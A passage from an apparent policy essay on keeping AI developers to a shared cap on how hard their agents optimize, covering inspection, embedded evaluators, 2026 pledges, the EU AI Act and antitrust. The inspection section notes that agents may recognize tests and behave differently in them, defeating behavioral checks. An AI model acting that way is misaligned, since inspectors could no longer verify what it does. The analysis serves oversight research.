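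Six quarters is a long time for inspectors to look, since a developer that replaces its model every six months would release three versions in that time. The inspectors also don't have to be very reliable. If their chance of exposing a defector is the same each quarter, 1 in 9 is enough. The defector would then go unnoticed for nine quarters on average, but it might lose the other developer's cooperation almost immediately.

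An agreement is easier to keep when developers give up little by accepting the cap. If a lone defector would make 3.2 instead of 5, the agreement survives a delay of 22 quarters. Limits that barely reduce measured performance, such as pessimism with a good reward model, would therefore need little policing.

The discount factor δ must also reflect the chance that the competition ends. A developer might believe that whoever first automates AI research will win permanently. If it thinks someone is more likely than not to do so within a quarter, δ falls below 0.5, and even immediate discovery would not deter it from defecting.

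The example also assumes that developers earn more when everyone has a cap than when nobody does. If manufacturers would pay more for minimizers, P could be higher than R. The right-hand side of the condition would then be above 1, so no discount factor could sustain the agreement. The developers would prefer to drop their caps together, and suppliers who suffered from the minimizers' disputes would need a law to stop the developers from doing so.

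### What an inspector can check

Agreements and standards depend on finding out whether a developer has removed the cap on its agent's aim, and an agent's aim is harder to inspect than most of its other properties.

| Evidence | Where an inspector finds it | What it reveals about the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip counts, electricity use, cloud bills | Nothing |
| Permissions | Settings and access logs | What the agent may do, not what it is trying to achieve |
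| Test results | Tasks with a known stopping point | Whether the agent stops during tests |
| Training objective | Scoring rules, penalties, choice of tasks | What the developer rewarded, though the agent may have learned something else |

An inspector can easily test the purchasing agent by setting up a simulated market with a reliable supplier at 95 cents and another at 88 cents that takes a few more queries to find, then checking whether the agent stops at the first. If a retrained agent kept searching in only 5% of orders, 60 such tests would have about a 95% chance of catching it. But this calculation doesn't hold if the agent recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did. The tests also cover only the instructions the inspector used, which a manager could change afterwards.

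Training code can reveal more. An inspector could quickly see whether an order under €1 earns a fixed score or one that rises with every cent saved. A reward model trained on customers' ratings is much harder to inspect, because the preference for lower prices is spread through millions of numbers. Even full access may not be enough. Someone who examined each change in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update separately would probably have approved them all, as the company's own staff did.

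Reading training code requires access to a developer's internal systems. In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving this access to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would have about as much access as an employee. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, so they could in principle notice when a developer removed a cap.

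Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement has so far worked less well than promised. He says developers give evaluators access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Those secrets probably include a developer's training objectives.

The evaluators may also lack independence. Holland & Knight note that Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors answer to the government, but Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. An evaluator with a contract that large may be reluctant to report that its client has broken a promise.

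### What a standard would have to specify

Inspectors also need a definition of the limit they are checking. For an aspiration-based agent, a standard could set the acceptable range and how many more searches the agent may make once it has an offer in that range. For a quantilizer, the standard would have to fix the fraction q and the base distribution, and for a KL-penalized agent, the penalty strength, the scale of the rewards and the reference model.

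A standard that left out the base distribution or the reference model would be nearly useless, because a developer could reset that distribution or model with each new version until little of the limit was left. The standard would also have to cover any agents that the bounded agent launches.

No existing standard appears to specify a bounded aim. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes a voluntary process for identifying and reducing risks. A company could follow both and still sell a system that aims to reduce costs as far as possible.

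Competitors can agree on technical measures, though. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A common scale for how reliably agents stop would be a similar project. It could start from OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target, if someone other than OpenAI ran the test.

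### Promises made in 2026

There is no standard for bounded aims, so the nearest evidence comes from developers' promises to slow down, test their models or admit inspectors. These promises did not limit how hard an agent pursues its goal, so they apply to bounded designs only by analogy.

No other company made a pledge to match Anthropic's pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. A rival that kept developing broke no agreement, and Anthropic could not secure a rival's restraint by restraining itself, so the condition for joint restraint never applied. Anthropic also judged its own compliance and could rewrite the pledge. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise also leaves the decision to Anthropic, and Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover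 that it was wrong.

In July, more than 1,300 employees, drawn from every American frontier developer, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It called on the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. The letter committed nobody to slowing down, but the effort it called for would help create the means to check compliance with an agreement, which are lacking now. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, favor preparing the option to pace development without yet deciding to use it.

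In September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight describe one possible checkpoint, in which a model that can do something dangerous, such as breaking into software unaided, must pass certain alignment tests before its developer takes it further. A bounded aim would fit this format well. For example, an agent that could break into software might have to show that it stops when it reaches its target.

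Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Amodei's November proposals were more specific, and included asking Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). For a developer that releases a new model every six months, 14 days is about 8% of the interval and 90 days is about half. An evaluator could check compliance fairly easily from usage logs because the rule depends on dates, but the check would not reveal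 anything about the model's aim.

The proposals also include risk assessments before training and tests that would let the government block an unsafe model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The article quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks slowing development is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

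On September 29, between Amodei's two essays, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes it as a 308-word document with four layers of control: each company should monitor its models' capabilities, empower an internal team to verify its controls, submit to an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. The accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and AI Central argues that every signatory was already doing what it describes. If so, signing required no change from the companies, which makes it a weak test of whether they would keep a promise that required them to give something up.

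| Commitment | What binds | Who checks | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Company policy | Anthropic | Every other developer |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing | Nobody | Companies as such, since employees signed |
| Amodei's September plan | Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | Evaluators, where Anthropic grants access | Developers that have made no such promise |
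| OpenAI's response | Its promise to admit evaluators | Evaluators, where OpenAI grants access | The same |
| Amodei's November plan | Anthropic's own 14-day rule; the rest needs a law | Anthropic and its evaluators | Other developers, unless Congress acts |
| White House Accord, September | Nothing legally | Internal teams and auditors the companies choose | Everyone but Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |

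Customers have seen little sign of a slowdown since the September essay. OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Freedom Bunker reports that Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Neither company had promised to release models more slowly. Anthropic has gone further on its own. It has postponed training its next model and, according to Freedom Bunker, is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

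### What binding rules add

A law can make an agreement unnecessary by reducing what a defector gains. In the two-developer example, dropping the cap earns a developer an extra €200 million a quarter. If inspectors have a 1-in-9 chance of catching a defector each quarter, a fine of €1.8 billion cancels that gain on average. The developer would then comply even if it didn't care about future profits or trust its rival.

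The European Union's AI Act allows fines of roughly this size. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, about Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum is about $2 billion. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, whereas the White House Accord covers only its signatories.

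But the Act doesn't require agents to have bounded aims. A developer could evaluate a cost minimizer, document its risks, add safeguards and sell it. The Act could still help bounded designs indirectly if a developer decided that limiting optimization was the cheapest way to reduce a serious risk.

Illinois's audit law addresses a different weakness, the developer's control over the evidence about its own conduct. But auditors can only check a developer against written requirements. If the developer's safety plan doesn't mention a cap, an auditor has no reason to object when the developer removes it. The developer could write the cap into its plan, but that would give its lawyers a reason to advise against having a cap.

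Mowshowitz doubts that even written requirements would stop a determined company. He worries that a developer could easily manipulate a risk report, and he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept another as its actual policy. Anthropic's proposals for federal law focus on testing, external evaluators, disclosure and accountability to the government, so a bounded-aim rule would have to be added.

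### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement among competitors may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and simple agreements to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

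A court's choice between these approaches could decide the case. Suppose every frontier developer promised not to sell an agent that searches for boxes below €1. Manufacturers would lose a product that some of them want, and a court might call this a limit on output. If the developers instead agreed only on how to test whether an agent stops, and each decided for itself what to sell, the agreement would be much easier to defend but would do less to protect the cap. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts an agreement to slow development together with an agreement to share safety research while each company sets its own schedule.

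A good safety reason might not make the first kind of agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing a loss of competition against other kinds of benefits.

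In the best-known European precedent, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 over an arrangement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. Diesel cars can inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. The three companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and assured one another that they would not clean the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. Although they had not fixed prices, the Commission treated the agreement to restrict technical development as a cartel in itself, which it had never done before.

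The carmakers had in effect agreed to satisfice on pollution. An AI agreement would have the opposite purpose, since developers would give up performance to protect the public. But the decision, which doesn't bind American courts, shows that competitors can break the law by agreeing that a certain quality is good enough, even if they remain free to set their own prices. The Commission didn't object to some of the carmakers' other cooperation, including a standard shape for the neck of the AdBlue tank. A shared test for bounded agents is similar to that standard, whereas a shared ceiling on performance is closer to the carmakers' agreement on tank size.

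On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. According to Newsday's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay.

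The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, in which employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. So by the plaintiffs' account, a developer acting alone could cap its agents, and all four could lobby for a law requiring caps.

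The defense that has drawn the most attention is procedural. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, a private alternative to court, and that the plaintiffs opposed this in October. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 16, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

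The defendants could argue that praising an essay in public is not an agreement to do anything. The models that OpenAI and Google have released since then would support that argument, and they also suggest that the September statements have done little to restrain anyone. A firmer commitment with dates and penalties would protect a bounded design better, but it would also give the plaintiffs better evidence of an agreement.

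Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

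Officials have also been skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

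Guidance would help developers share tests for bounded agents, but it might not cover a joint promise to sell nothing else. It also wouldn't stop customers from suing when an agency decides not to, and under American law they can recover three times their losses if they win.

### Who gains from an agreement

Ferguson's remark about moats reflects a common objection that the companies proposing these rules would benefit from them. The American Conservative argues that the rules would create a cartel and crush new companies with costs that only rich ones could afford. The $200 million a year that Anthropic is paying Accenture is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The same fee would be 40% of revenue for a company that brought in $500 million a year, although a smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators.

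Lawmakers can exempt small companies. Lawfare describes provisions that apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but adds that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the cost of compliance. An exemption also weakens protection for bounded designs. If only large developers had to cap their agents, a small developer could sell minimizers until it reached the threshold, and a large customer could build its own.

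The entrenchment objection applies more to a rule about audits than to one about aims. A start-up can add a price ceiling to an agent by writing one sentence, and testing the agent in a simulated market with two suppliers costs little. But it is expensive to prove that the agent's training did not reward it for going further. A standard that relied on behavioral tests would be cheaper for new companies but easier to cheat.

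In comments quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei's plan would give officials a kill switch over AI without any plan to constrain those officials. A regulator could misuse a power to block models, but a published test with a fixed passing score would give it less discretion than a general power to decide which models are safe.

Other critics worry about competitors that never join an agreement. Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an agreement slowed American developers by 25% and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear in two to four years. This assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on American ones, but those that train on American models' outputs would slow down too. Amodei wants tighter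 controls on chip exports to preserve the lead.

Outsiders make an agreement harder to keep even if they never catch up. Suppose they sell minimizers and take enough customers from the two complying developers to reduce R from 3 to 2.4. If T and P stay the same, the agreement then survives a delay of four quarters instead of six.

Open models are the hardest to include in an agreement, because users can change the models' aims. A country could instead regulate the companies that use agents, whichever model they run. A manufacturer that had to give its purchasing agent a ceiling could meet the requirement with Claude, DeepSeek's model or one it had modified. Foreign and open models would then have no advantage from being outside the agreement, at least among customers in that country. But inspectors would have to check the instructions of thousands of manufacturers instead of the training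 records of a few developers.
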